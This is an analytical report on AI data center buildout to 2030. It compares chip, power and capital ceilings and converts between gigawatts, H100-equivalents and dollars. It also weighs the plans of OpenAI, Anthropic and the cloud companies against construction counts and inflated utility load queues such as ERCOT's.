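# Do projections of AI compute demand exceed what capital, power and chip factories can supply?

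## What is being added up, and in what units?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialized chips in data centers, and many parties now forecast how much of this computing capacity the world will need by 2030. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, set targets for their own use; they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, announce their capital expenditure (capex), the amount they will spend on buildings and chips. Utilities report how much power data centers have requested, and analysts sell investors forecasts of the total. Adding up the plans or forecasts of individual firms, sites or utilities gives a bottom-up projection. The projected capacity can be built only if it fits under each supply ceiling, the most that one input (chips, power or money) could support by a given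 date.

The totals are hard to compare because they come in three units. Utilities and site developers plan in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, which measure how much power a data center can draw. Chip makers plan in chips, and lenders and shareholders in dollars. A total in one unit cannot stand in for a total in another, because the inputs take very unequal shares of the cost. In *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on an investor news site, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated that the foundry, which manufactures the processors, receives about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or 2.5 to 3 percent of the capital cost. A one-gigawatt site then uses about $1.3 billion of electricity a year. An investor with the tens of billions needed for the project still cannot build it if the foundry has no spare output or the utility has no spare power, and a dollar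 total would not reveal either shortage.

### The minimum rule

A data center needs chips, power and money together, in roughly fixed proportions at any one time. The capacity that the industry can build in a year is therefore the smallest of the three amounts that the inputs allow:

**G = min( C ÷ h , P ÷ u , M ÷ d )**

G is the new capacity in gigawatts. C is the computing power of the chips that factories deliver that year, and h is the computing power that fills one gigawatt. P is the new power that sites can connect, and u corrects it for cooling and power losses. M is the money available, and d is the cost in dollars of one gigawatt. The input that gives the lowest of the three results is the binding constraint, and increasing the others would not raise G. Without h, u and d, the three terms would be in different units and could not be compared.

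The rule is a simplification because the inputs affect one another. All three limits came up on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) of NVIDIA, the largest seller of AI chips, held in August 2026 (NVIDIA's fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100 percent the next year, while supply allowed about 70 percent. The company has since raised that outlook to about 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said that buyers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. Kress added that frontier labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. She also said that memory prices were rising more than the company had expected and that price increases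 for its own products would follow. Scarce memory thus both limits C and raises d, so a chip shortage reduces what a given budget can buy.

### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

A figure in gigawatts can refer to either IT load or facility power. IT load is the power that servers, their chips and the switches connecting them draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT load is power usage effectiveness, or PUE, the u in the formula. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, allows for a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7 where a source may have quoted facility power. In that range, one gigawatt of facility power supports 0.59 to 0.91 GW of IT load. Technology companies more often quote IT load, while utilities have to supply the whole site.

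Chips vary even more, so a raw count of them is not much use. The common remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second on paper and divides it by the 1,979 trillion of Nvidia's H100. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Blackwell followed it, and Nvidia began production shipments of the next generation, Vera Rubin, in August 2026. Combining Epoch's power and performance figures from September 2026 gives the h of the formula for several chips:

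| Chip | IT load per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per GW of IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100/H200 (Hopper) | 1,453 W | 1.00 | about 690,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 871 W | 0.66 | about 750,000 |
| Google TPU (fleet average) | – | – | about 1,010,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | about 1,210,000 |

By this reckoning, Blackwell provides about 76 percent more computing power per gigawatt than Hopper. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post that retells figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives a gain of 47 percent, probably because it counts only the chip's power, not the whole server's. It puts the gain from Blackwell to Rubin at 83 percent. If that gain held for whole servers, a gigawatt of Rubin would contain about 2.2 million H100e, but this estimate is weak because it relies on a second-hand figure.

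Site records give an independent check on the speed of the change. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the record for computing capacity at a single site was doubling every 7 months. In September, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reported that the record for power capacity was doubling every 10 months. Together, these rates imply that computing power per gigawatt rises by a little over 40 percent a year, which agrees with Epoch's separate estimate that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year.

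An H100e is still a figure from a specification sheet, and how fast a chip serves a real model also depends on its memory and on the links between chips. Kress put Vera Rubin's throughput per megawatt at 30 times that of the late Blackwell systems, while peak 8-bit operations rose 83 percent. Nvidia has an interest in the larger number, but the gap is wide enough that a forecast in H100e may be a poor guide to how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads or writes) a gigawatt can produce.

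### Dollars per gigawatt

Huang is the usual source for the price of a gigawatt of AI data center capacity. In August 2025, on NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), he put it at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. That leaves $15 billion to $25 billion for everything else, mainly the building, land, construction labor, and electrical and cooling plant. Huang returned to the subject in November, on NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and again in June 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026), a trade news site, reported a much higher figure for the near future. The August 2026 call included another set of figures.

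| Date | Whole data center, per GW | Nvidia's part, per GW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $50–60 billion | about $35 billion | NVIDIA |
| November 2025 | not given | Hopper $20–25 billion, Blackwell about $30 billion, Rubin higher | NVIDIA |
| June 2026 | $50–60 billion, "soon" $80–100 billion | not given | SiliconANGLE |
| August 2026 | $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years earlier | Hopper $18 billion, Blackwell $25 billion, Vera Rubin $40 billion | NVIDIA |

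The figures for Hopper and Blackwell both fell between November 2025 and August 2026, although neither product had changed. These are round numbers that a seller gave to its investors, and a high number makes the seller's prospects look better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a lower estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, made up of $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the rest. The total is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, because overheads use some of that power and leave less for servers. Huang did not specify on these calls which measure applies to his figures.

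The price also depends on who designs the chips. Rasgon estimated that custom processors from companies such as Google, which carry margins of around 50 percent, would let the same capital fund nearly 19 percent more racks. Older rules of thumb, such as those for general-purpose computing, don't help with these estimates. In SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026), the analyst Zeus Kerravala reported Huang's figure for that kind of computing as $3 billion to $5 billion per gigawatt.

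Each new chip generation raises the price of a gigawatt, but raises its computing power by more. Dividing Nvidia's August 2026 figures by the H100e in a gigawatt gives about $26,000 per H100e for Hopper, $21,000 for Blackwell and, on the weaker Rubin estimate, $18,000. A budget can therefore buy more computing power each year even if it buys fewer gigawatts. Converting dollars to gigawatts gives only a rough answer. Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027. If every dollar went into AI data centers, which it will not, that would pay for 22 GW at $60 billion each but only 13 GW at $100 billion.

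The factors can even change which input is the limit. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that in some year factories deliver chips worth 20 million H100e, sites connect 18 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.3, and investors supply $900 billion. With Blackwell chips at $50 billion a gigawatt, there would be enough chips for 16.7 GW, enough power for 13.8 GW and enough money for 18 GW, so power is the limit. With Rubin chips at $60 billion a gigawatt, the same 20 million H100e would fill only 9.1 GW, while power would allow 13.8 GW and money 15 GW, so chips are the limit. A forecaster who counts only gigawatts would see new capacity fall by a third and miss that new computing power rises from 16.6 million H100e to 20 million.

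### Yearly additions and total stock

The minimum rule applies to the capacity the industry installs in a year, because only new capacity draws on that year's chips, grid connections and capital. Labs and cloud companies usually disclose the total in place on a given date. OpenAI's total tripled from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024 and reached 1.9 GW a year later, so it added 0.4 GW in 2024 and 1.3 GW in 2025. Kress expected the neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to reach 8 GW by the end of 2026, up from about 3 GW a year earlier, so they would add about 5 GW in 2026.

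The stock of computing power and the amount added each year also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of the year before. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales held level instead, the stock would still rise for years.

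Chips start running some time after they are sold. Sellers had shipped roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A ceiling on factory output therefore limits the capacity in service some months later.

Replacing the chips at an existing site uses up chips and money but needs no new grid connection, so it doesn't change a total in gigawatts. Nvidia has secured a campus at Portsmouth where the first 4.25 GW will serve OpenAI, and Kress said the site could go through several generations of chips over 20 years. Refitting one gigawatt of IT load from Hopper to Rubin would raise its computing capacity from 690,000 H100e to perhaps 2.2 million.

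### Converting OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI's disclosure of 1,900 MW (1.9 GW) for the end of 2025 is the best documented of any frontier lab's, but converting it to H100 equivalents (H100e) still requires several assumptions. Epoch AI puts a 90 percent chance on the figure being IT load. Its model allows 50 MW either way for rounding and includes an accuracy adjustment that skews slightly upward, which gives a median of 1,950 MW. It then divides that power among the chips Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded, assuming a delay of about three months between sale and use. Each chip is assigned its share of server power plus about 14 percent for switches and other equipment. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

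A simpler calculation gives a similar figure. A fleet with about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips holds some 945,000 H100e per gigawatt, so 1.9 GW comes to 1.8 million. If the 1.9 GW were facility power, the answer would drop to just over a million. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill by the going rental price of chips and got 1.64 million. None of these figures includes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add as much as 25 percent.

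Converting the same 1.9 GW to dollars widens the range. At Huang's $50 billion to $60 billion a gigawatt, it comes to $95 billion to $114 billion. That is probably too high for this fleet, since Huang was pricing new data centers and Hopper chips drew about half of OpenAI's power. An equal mix of Nvidia's August 2026 figures for Hopper and Blackwell, plus $20 billion a gigawatt for everything else, gives about $79 billion. Epoch's $44 billion per gigawatt of server power is about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT load, or $73 billion in all. If the 1.9 GW is facility power, Epoch's lower figure per gigawatt gives $57 billion.

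The dispute is thus over a factor of two, even though the fleet already exists and OpenAI has published its size. OpenAI rents the fleet from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others rather than paying the capital cost itself. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, and the equipment cost those companies several times as much.

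## How much do AI labs and cloud companies plan to build?

Companies announce data centers at very different stages, from projects with no site to buildings that already have a roof and cooling plant. Planned capacity falls into three groups, from least to most firm. An aspiration is a target that no supplier, landlord or utility has yet agreed to meet. A signed contract binds another party, although it may include conditions or let one side leave early. Capacity under construction has crews working on the site, which outsiders can check.

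### OpenAI

OpenAI's plans are the easiest to compare with a record because the company has published its past capacity. In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI told its investors that it had identified more than 8 GW and was "planning 30GW by 2030". Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quoted the memo and reported, from an unnamed source, that OpenAI could see where another 14 GW would come from. That leaves about 8 GW of the target with no stated origin. Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030* described a company graphic that also gave the 30 GW figure. OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors that it was pulling ahead of Anthropic, so it had a reason to choose a large number.

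OpenAI's nearer goal is firmer. In January 2025 it committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed 10 GW, having added more than 3 GW in 90 days. That total counts contracted capacity, since OpenAI had only 1.9 GW in use four months earlier. Amazon accounted for 2 GW of the newest 3 GW, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Over the same period, OpenAI pulled back from an expansion in Texas, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway.

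鲍 and 张, writing in Chinese for the financial news site Wallstreetcn in September 2026, listed OpenAI's main contracts. Oracle has agreed to provide 6 GW, most of it still in development. Amazon's contract is worth $138 billion over eight years and includes 2 GW of Amazon's own Trainium chips. OpenAI has also promised Microsoft another $250 billion of cloud spending, with no published timetable. Broadcom, which helps OpenAI make its first custom chip, plans to deploy 1.3 GW of it in Broadcom's fiscal 2027, but warned that the actual date would depend on land, power and building shells. In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a partnership covering 10 GW of chips, with a first phase due in the second half of 2026. Some of those chips will presumably go into data centers that Oracle and others rent to OpenAI, so adding the 10 GW to Oracle's 6 GW would probably count some capacity twice.

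OpenAI has also begun to lead its own projects. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had contracted the utility Georgia Power to deliver 3.2 GW between 2028 and 2032. The project could cost more than $30 billion, a figure that excludes the chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The same article describes a 10 GW site in southern Ohio where OpenAI hopes to break ground. This is probably the Portsmouth campus that Nvidia has secured. OpenAI might borrow up to $500 billion for it, with Nvidia guaranteeing as much as half. The full amount would be $50 billion a gigawatt, the low end of the range Jensen Huang quoted in 2025.

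OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, which Epoch AI interprets as perhaps 12 GW at the end of the year. Epoch AI also cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. Together, these figures imply that OpenAI would add about 6.5 GW in 2027, five times what it added in 2025.

Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported in July that OpenAI had raised its forecast of compute spending through 2030 by a quarter, to $750 billion. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing for an average of about 1.25 GW, or roughly $13 billion per gigawatt-year. Growing from 1.9 GW through 5.5 GW and 12 GW to its target of 30 GW at the end of 2030 would use about 75 gigawatt-years, so the budget allows only $10 billion per gigawatt-year. The budget would cover the target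 if rents fell by about a quarter, or if growth were slower for several years and the last gigawatts arrived late in 2030. The second case would require more growth in a single year than any firm has managed.

Some figures are much less firm than the 30 GW. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, internally floated building 250 GW by 2033, according to The Information. That is about a third of peak power consumption in the United States, and no contract or budget supports it.

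### Anthropic

Figures on Anthropic's plans come mainly from the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it published on October 26, 2026 and has since amended. They deserve more trust than figures in a memo because a company that misstates its obligations in a prospectus risks lawsuits. However, they are in dollars, and press reports of the prospectus give totals that differ by hundreds of billions. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) added $417 billion of agreements that start in 2026 and 2027 to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity. Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) took its headline number from the November 10 amendment.

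The gap arises because Anthropic reports several overlapping measures, which Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) separates. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Since then it had signed or amended agreements worth about $245 billion more. Its table of commitments excludes the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips from 2028 to 2031.

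Of the $900.9 billion, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, partly because some power and building agreements run for 20 years. The $451.6 billion is about 60 percent of OpenAI's forecast for roughly the same years, but Anthropic has signed contracts for its amount.

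Signed commitments also differ in how easily a party can leave them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of less binding arrangements, which depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or carry termination rights. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that sum to fall due by September 2027. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, on 90 days' notice.

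In gigawatts, Anthropic has committed to about 15 GW "in the coming years", according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint*. Parekh also cites Measured AI, a newsletter on AI construction, which expects Anthropic to have 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. The three largest chip deals with published sizes make up most of the 15 GW:

- Amazon is to provide up to 5 GW of Trainium capacity, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.
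- Google and Broadcom are to supply about 3.5 GW of TPUs from 2027 through 2031, according to the same article.
- AMD is to sell Anthropic up to 2 GW of chips, which the two companies want to have running in 2027, although *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that they had yet to choose the data centers.

Two of these three are maximums. The rest comes from Microsoft, SpaceX and a long list of smaller firms, several of them former bitcoin miners that already had grid connections. One of these, Hut 8, has started a campus in Louisiana that should begin computing in the second quarter of 2027. The campus will draw 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of usable compute, a ratio of 1.35. If Anthropic's 15 GW is facility power with the same ratio, it amounts to only 11 GW of IT load. Hut 8 is also developing a Texas site for the cloud company Lambda. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion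 Lambda Cloud Deal*, citing Reuters, reports that Lambda will charge Anthropic $35 billion for about 350 MW. That is $100 billion a gigawatt, a high price partly because it covers years of operation and Lambda's margin as well as the equipment.

Companies can lease a building before anyone has ordered the chips for it. Under a newer approach it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases buildings early and chooses the chips about 12 to 18 months before it needs the computing power. Chip factories may therefore not yet have scheduled any production for a lease that starts in 2028.

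In an April memo, OpenAI estimated that its rival Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. Both ranges are below Measured AI's October projections, and Anthropic signed large contracts between April and October. Sherwood News' *Anthropic staffing up to build as much as 10 gigawatts* relays a report that Anthropic may build up to 10 GW itself over several years. Anthropic Direct looks like the first step toward that, so part of the 10 GW is probably already counted in the 15 GW.

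### SpaceXAI, Google and Meta

SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, builds computing capacity both to use and to rent out. It has leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its first large data center, in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that SpaceXAI was aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2, which would take a little over 1 GW of IT load if the site used only Blackwell chips.

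The frontier labs inside Google and Meta have few contracts of their own to count, because their parent companies own most of the chips and share them among many uses. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta uses much of its fleet to recommend ads and posts, and since late 2025 it has also rented compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.6 million H100e (90 percent interval, 1.0 million to 2.5 million) and that of Meta's lab at 1.0 million (0.6 million to 1.6 million).

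Adding OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI brings the five labs' total to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 7 GW at OpenAI's ratio of chips to power. That was less than 40 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates was then running worldwide, so adding up only the labs' plans would miss most of the market. The plans for Google, Meta and the many other users of AI chips are in the capital spending budgets of the large cloud companies.

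### Cloud company budgets

Listed companies give shareholders a forecast of their capital spending for the year and revise it every quarter. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, October 2026). Together they plan to spend as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. With most of the year gone, these forecasts are close to actual spending. They also include warehouses, offices and ordinary servers.

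Contracts commit companies to spending beyond the year their guidance covers. By late October 2026, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The count covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. It is good evidence of firm intent but a poor guide to timing, since some of the money will be paid in the 2040s and 2050s.

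TrendForce, a market research firm that sells forecasts to the electronics industry, projects spending one year beyond company guidance. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports its October 14 forecast for the same five American companies and four Chinese ones, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. It has raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 percent to 60 percent. The forecast roughly agrees with Colette Kress's $1.3 trillion for the five largest hyperscalers.

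Much of the increase in spending comes from higher server prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments grow by almost 36 percent, so the average server would cost about 40 percent more. The extra money pays for more powerful machines and scarce memory. TrendForce also attributes some of the higher capex to advance payments that suppliers require to reserve parts. Those payments add no capacity in the year companies make them.

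If all of it went into new AI data centers, $1.5 trillion would pay for 25 GW at $60 billion per gigawatt, or 15 GW at $100 billion. The forecast $920 billion of AI servers would fill 23 GW of Vera Rubin or 37 GW of Blackwell, based on Nvidia's August figures for its part of the spending on each gigawatt. This second estimate is crude because other firms also sell servers, at different prices.

Companies outside the nine add to these budgets. CoreWeave, the best known of the neoclouds, aims for more than 8 GW of active power by 2030 and had about $104 billion in outstanding orders at the end of June, according to 鲍 and 张. Labs' plans also appear in cloud companies' accounts, and Oracle, one of the nine, is the largest example. It reported $638 billion of contracted future revenue, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and a large part of that comes from OpenAI's 6 GW.

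### Counts of buildings

SemiAnalysis measures the plans another way, by tracking data center construction building by building. It sells the results as its Datacenter Industry Model, whose subscribers include investors. In October 2026, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecast that the world would add about 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027, roughly as much as it had built in total up to 2024, and reported that 60 GW was already under construction.

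Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues base their forecast on two leading indicators: the number of megawatts on which American hyperscalers start construction each quarter, which they describe as the highest ever, and leasing by companies that rent their buildings. They then adjust for developers whose timetables look too ambitious, citing an Oracle site in New Mexico whose delay they had flagged in April. Their headline figure for leases signed in 2026 is $1.3 trillion, which covers lease contracts in general. The text gives slightly under $1 trillion for leases that are "binding / non-cancellable", and only this smaller total should be counted as firm commitments. The remaining $300 billion or so is presumably in contracts that a tenant can still cancel or that depend on some condition.

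Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter, disputes the forecast. On the *All-In* podcast he showed an earlier version, which projected 43 GW for 2027, and said he expected only about 25 GW. According to SemiAnalysis, he offered a "hunch" and no count of his own. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues responded with pictures of 40 campuses, all due in 2027, that total more than 24 GW. Most are more than half finished and already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. They say several hundred other sites are also well advanced.

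If the 40 campuses open on time, everything else in the world could add only about 1 GW before Gerstner's total of 25 GW was passed. He could still be right if many of them slip into 2028. The SemiAnalysis forecast is also demanding, since it requires most of the 60 GW now under construction to be finished within about 14 months. The dispute may also be partly about what "built" means, because a finished hall with power but no chips counts toward the 50 GW. At $60 billion a gigawatt, filling 50 GW with chips would take $3 trillion, twice what TrendForce expects the nine largest buyers to spend. Their budgets would pay in full for about 25 GW, which matches Gerstner's number. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues themselves think that memory and processors may replace data centers as the main shortage in 2027 and 2028.

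The best-known forecasts for 2030 cover only the United States. S&P Global's *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026) forecasts that American data center capacity will grow from 62.2 GW in March 2026 to 151.7 GW by 2030, or about 19 GW a year if growth is even. S&P Global sells market data to investors and companies, and the article, which draws on its technology research arm, 451 Research, and its energy analysts, also advertises its paid data platform. The total includes every kind of data center, from a bank's own server rooms to the largest AI campuses. The share in leased and hyperscale sites rises from 39 percent in 2019 to a forecast 76 percent in 2030. BloombergNEF, a research firm that sells to investors and the energy industry, forecasts slower growth. It expects data centers' demand on American power supplies to rise from 56 GW to 194 GW by 2035, or about 15 GW a year.

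The two sets of counts seem to measure capacity differently. S&P Global counts more capacity in the United States alone in March 2026 than Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count worldwide at the end of 2024. Fifteen months of building could explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it. The most likely reason is that S&P Global includes older company server rooms that SemiAnalysis leaves out. It may also count facility power where SemiAnalysis counts IT load. A gigawatt on the SemiAnalysis list would then support more computing than one of S&P Global's.

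### The raw total

The sum includes only new capacity, for 2027 and for 2027 through 2030. For OpenAI, it uses 5.5 GW at the end of 2026, 12 GW at the end of 2027 and 30 GW at the end of 2030. Of the 30 GW, the 10 GW OpenAI had secured by April and the 3.2 GW from Georgia Power are treated as signed, and the other 17 GW or so, including the Ohio campus, as aspiration. Anthropic's capacity is assumed to grow from 5 GW to 15 GW, with nothing added after 2028 because it has no published figure for later years. CoreWeave's 8 GW includes capacity it already runs.

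The cloud companies' entry is the largest and the least certain. It comes from dividing TrendForce's $1.5 trillion for 2027 by $60 billion to $100 billion a gigawatt, and assuming that the nine companies spend the same amount in each of the next three years. That assumption is cautious, because their spending doubled in 2026, but it could still be wrong. The entry includes Google's and Meta's labs. The expansion of Colossus 2 is excluded because it belongs to 2026.

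The planned total for 2027 is 26 to 36 GW, between Gerstner's figure and SemiAnalysis's. The four-year total is roughly 100 to 140 GW, and signed contracts and next year's budgets cover only about 30% of it. Both totals count many gigawatts twice, because the labs rent most of their capacity from the cloud companies, and neither allows for delays.

| Plan | Status | Added in 2027 (GW) | Added 2027–2030 (GW) |
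|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, secured capacity | signed, some under construction | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| OpenAI, rest of the 30 GW target | aspiration | – | 17 |
| Anthropic, about 15 GW committed | signed, some conditional | 4.5 | 10 |
| CoreWeave, 2030 goal | aspiration | – | 8 |
| Nine cloud providers, 2027 capex | budget, partly signed | 15–25 | 15–25 |
| Nine cloud providers, same capex in 2028–2030 | aspiration | – | 45–75 |
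| **Raw total** | | **26–36** | **about 103–143** |
| *For comparison, not added:* | | | |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, world | 60 GW under construction | about 50 | – |
| Gerstner, world | personal estimate | about 25 | – |
| S&P Global, United States, all data centers | forecast | 15–19 | 75–80 |

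## How much of the total is likely to be real?

A single gigawatt can appear several times in that raw total. Suppose Oracle leases a 1 GW data center from a developer, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents the computing to OpenAI. The developer announces the lease, Oracle reports the capex, Nvidia includes the chips in its sales outlook, OpenAI counts the capacity toward its 30 GW, and the local utility lists a request for the power. Counting all five would give 5 GW for a site that will draw 1 GW.

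Including only the companies that own the chips removes most of the double counting, because each chip has a single owner. This method misses projects that AI labs have begun to lead, such as OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, so those have to be added separately.

Some plans will also fail, and even a project with a tenant and permits can open a year late. But the most inflated figures are in the lists that utilities keep.

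### One project, several utilities

A large-load request is an application to a utility to connect a very large power user. Filing one costs little, and developers often file several for the same project. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) attributes these multiple filings to slow grid construction. A data center takes two or three years to design, permit and build, and the grid equipment that serves it often takes longer. Developers therefore ask several utilities for a price and a connection date, and sign with the one that makes the best offer.

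Under their service agreements, several utilities bill large customers for at least 50 to 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. But developers sign these agreements only after the utility has quoted its costs and a service date, so the terms don't reduce the number of early requests that go into many forecasts.

Utilities have trouble spotting duplicate data center proposals. Public interest groups told federal regulators in April 2025 that PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic, could not check whether a developer had proposed the same data center in two utilities' territories. Technology companies, as buyers, have the same problem. Meta's former energy strategy director said they were "getting the same project bid into them multiple times". A regulated utility also earns a return on what it builds, so it has little reason to doubt a large forecast.

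Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who now runs a grid software company, said that utilities were seeing five to ten times more data center requests than developers would build, according to CIO Dive. McKinsey, which advises power companies and data center investors, found in *Powering AI* that American requests were nine times as large as the new demand it expects by 2030. Contracted and high-confidence projects alone came to twice that demand.

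### What happened to requests in Texas

Texas publishes an unusually full record of large-load requests. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, had 445.8 GW of these requests in April 2026 for the years to 2033 (ERCOT, 2026). The record peak demand is about 85.5 GW. Developers had submitted no studies for 321 GW of the requests. Large loads already drawing power came to 5.9 GW, or 1.3 percent of the total, and another 3.2 GW had permission to start. Most of the requests are for later years, so the 1.3 percent doesn't show what share will eventually be completed.

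ERCOT has since begun to sort the requests. Under a procedure called Batch Zero, which ERCOT (2026) described in its June bulletin, it studies all projects of 75 MW or more together instead of one at a time. Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state legislators, gave the first results, as of July 28. The requests by then came to about 498 GW:

- 274 GW had no qualifying study.
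- 20 GW dropped out because the developers did not send a model of how the load would behave on the grid.
- 205 GW remained eligible, including 65 GW that counted as base load, meaning mature projects that receive their full power without another study.

ERCOT's official forecast had the same weakness as the queue because it relied on figures from local utilities. It put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, though ERCOT conceded in its monthly bulletin that few market participants found the second figure credible. In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT told the state regulator that it could either scale the forecast by the share of computing projects due by March 1, 2026 that had actually connected, or use the base load from Batch Zero. The regulator chose Batch Zero, so Texas will plan from a list of mature projects.

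In *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*, the energy consultancy Ascend Analytics assumes that 55.4 percent of proposed loads succeed, which gives a Texas demand of 120 GW in 2030. Utilities had reported 208 GW, counting only loads with a contract or a letter from a utility officer vouching for them. The letters account for much of the new load in such forecasts. An earlier ERCOT forecast for 2030 included 19.6 GW of new load under contract and 28.2 GW that rested on officer letters (Texas RE, 2026).

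Texas RE oversees grid reliability in Texas for the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* counted 15.9 GW of new load with approved planning studies and another 51 GW under review that could connect by the end of 2028. It described the growth as part of a North American trend that poses clear problems for having enough generation.

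The filters differ, but they give a fairly consistent picture:

| Requests | Share left after the filter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US utility pipelines, against expected 2030 demand | about 11% | McKinsey |
| All US requests, informal estimate | 10–20% | CIO Dive |
| Texas, July 2026, base load only | 13% | Vegas |
| AEP Ohio, after the utility imposed a large-load tariff | 19% | McKinsey |
| US contracted and high-confidence projects | about 50% | McKinsey |
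| Texas, loads proposed to utilities | 55% | Ascend Analytics |

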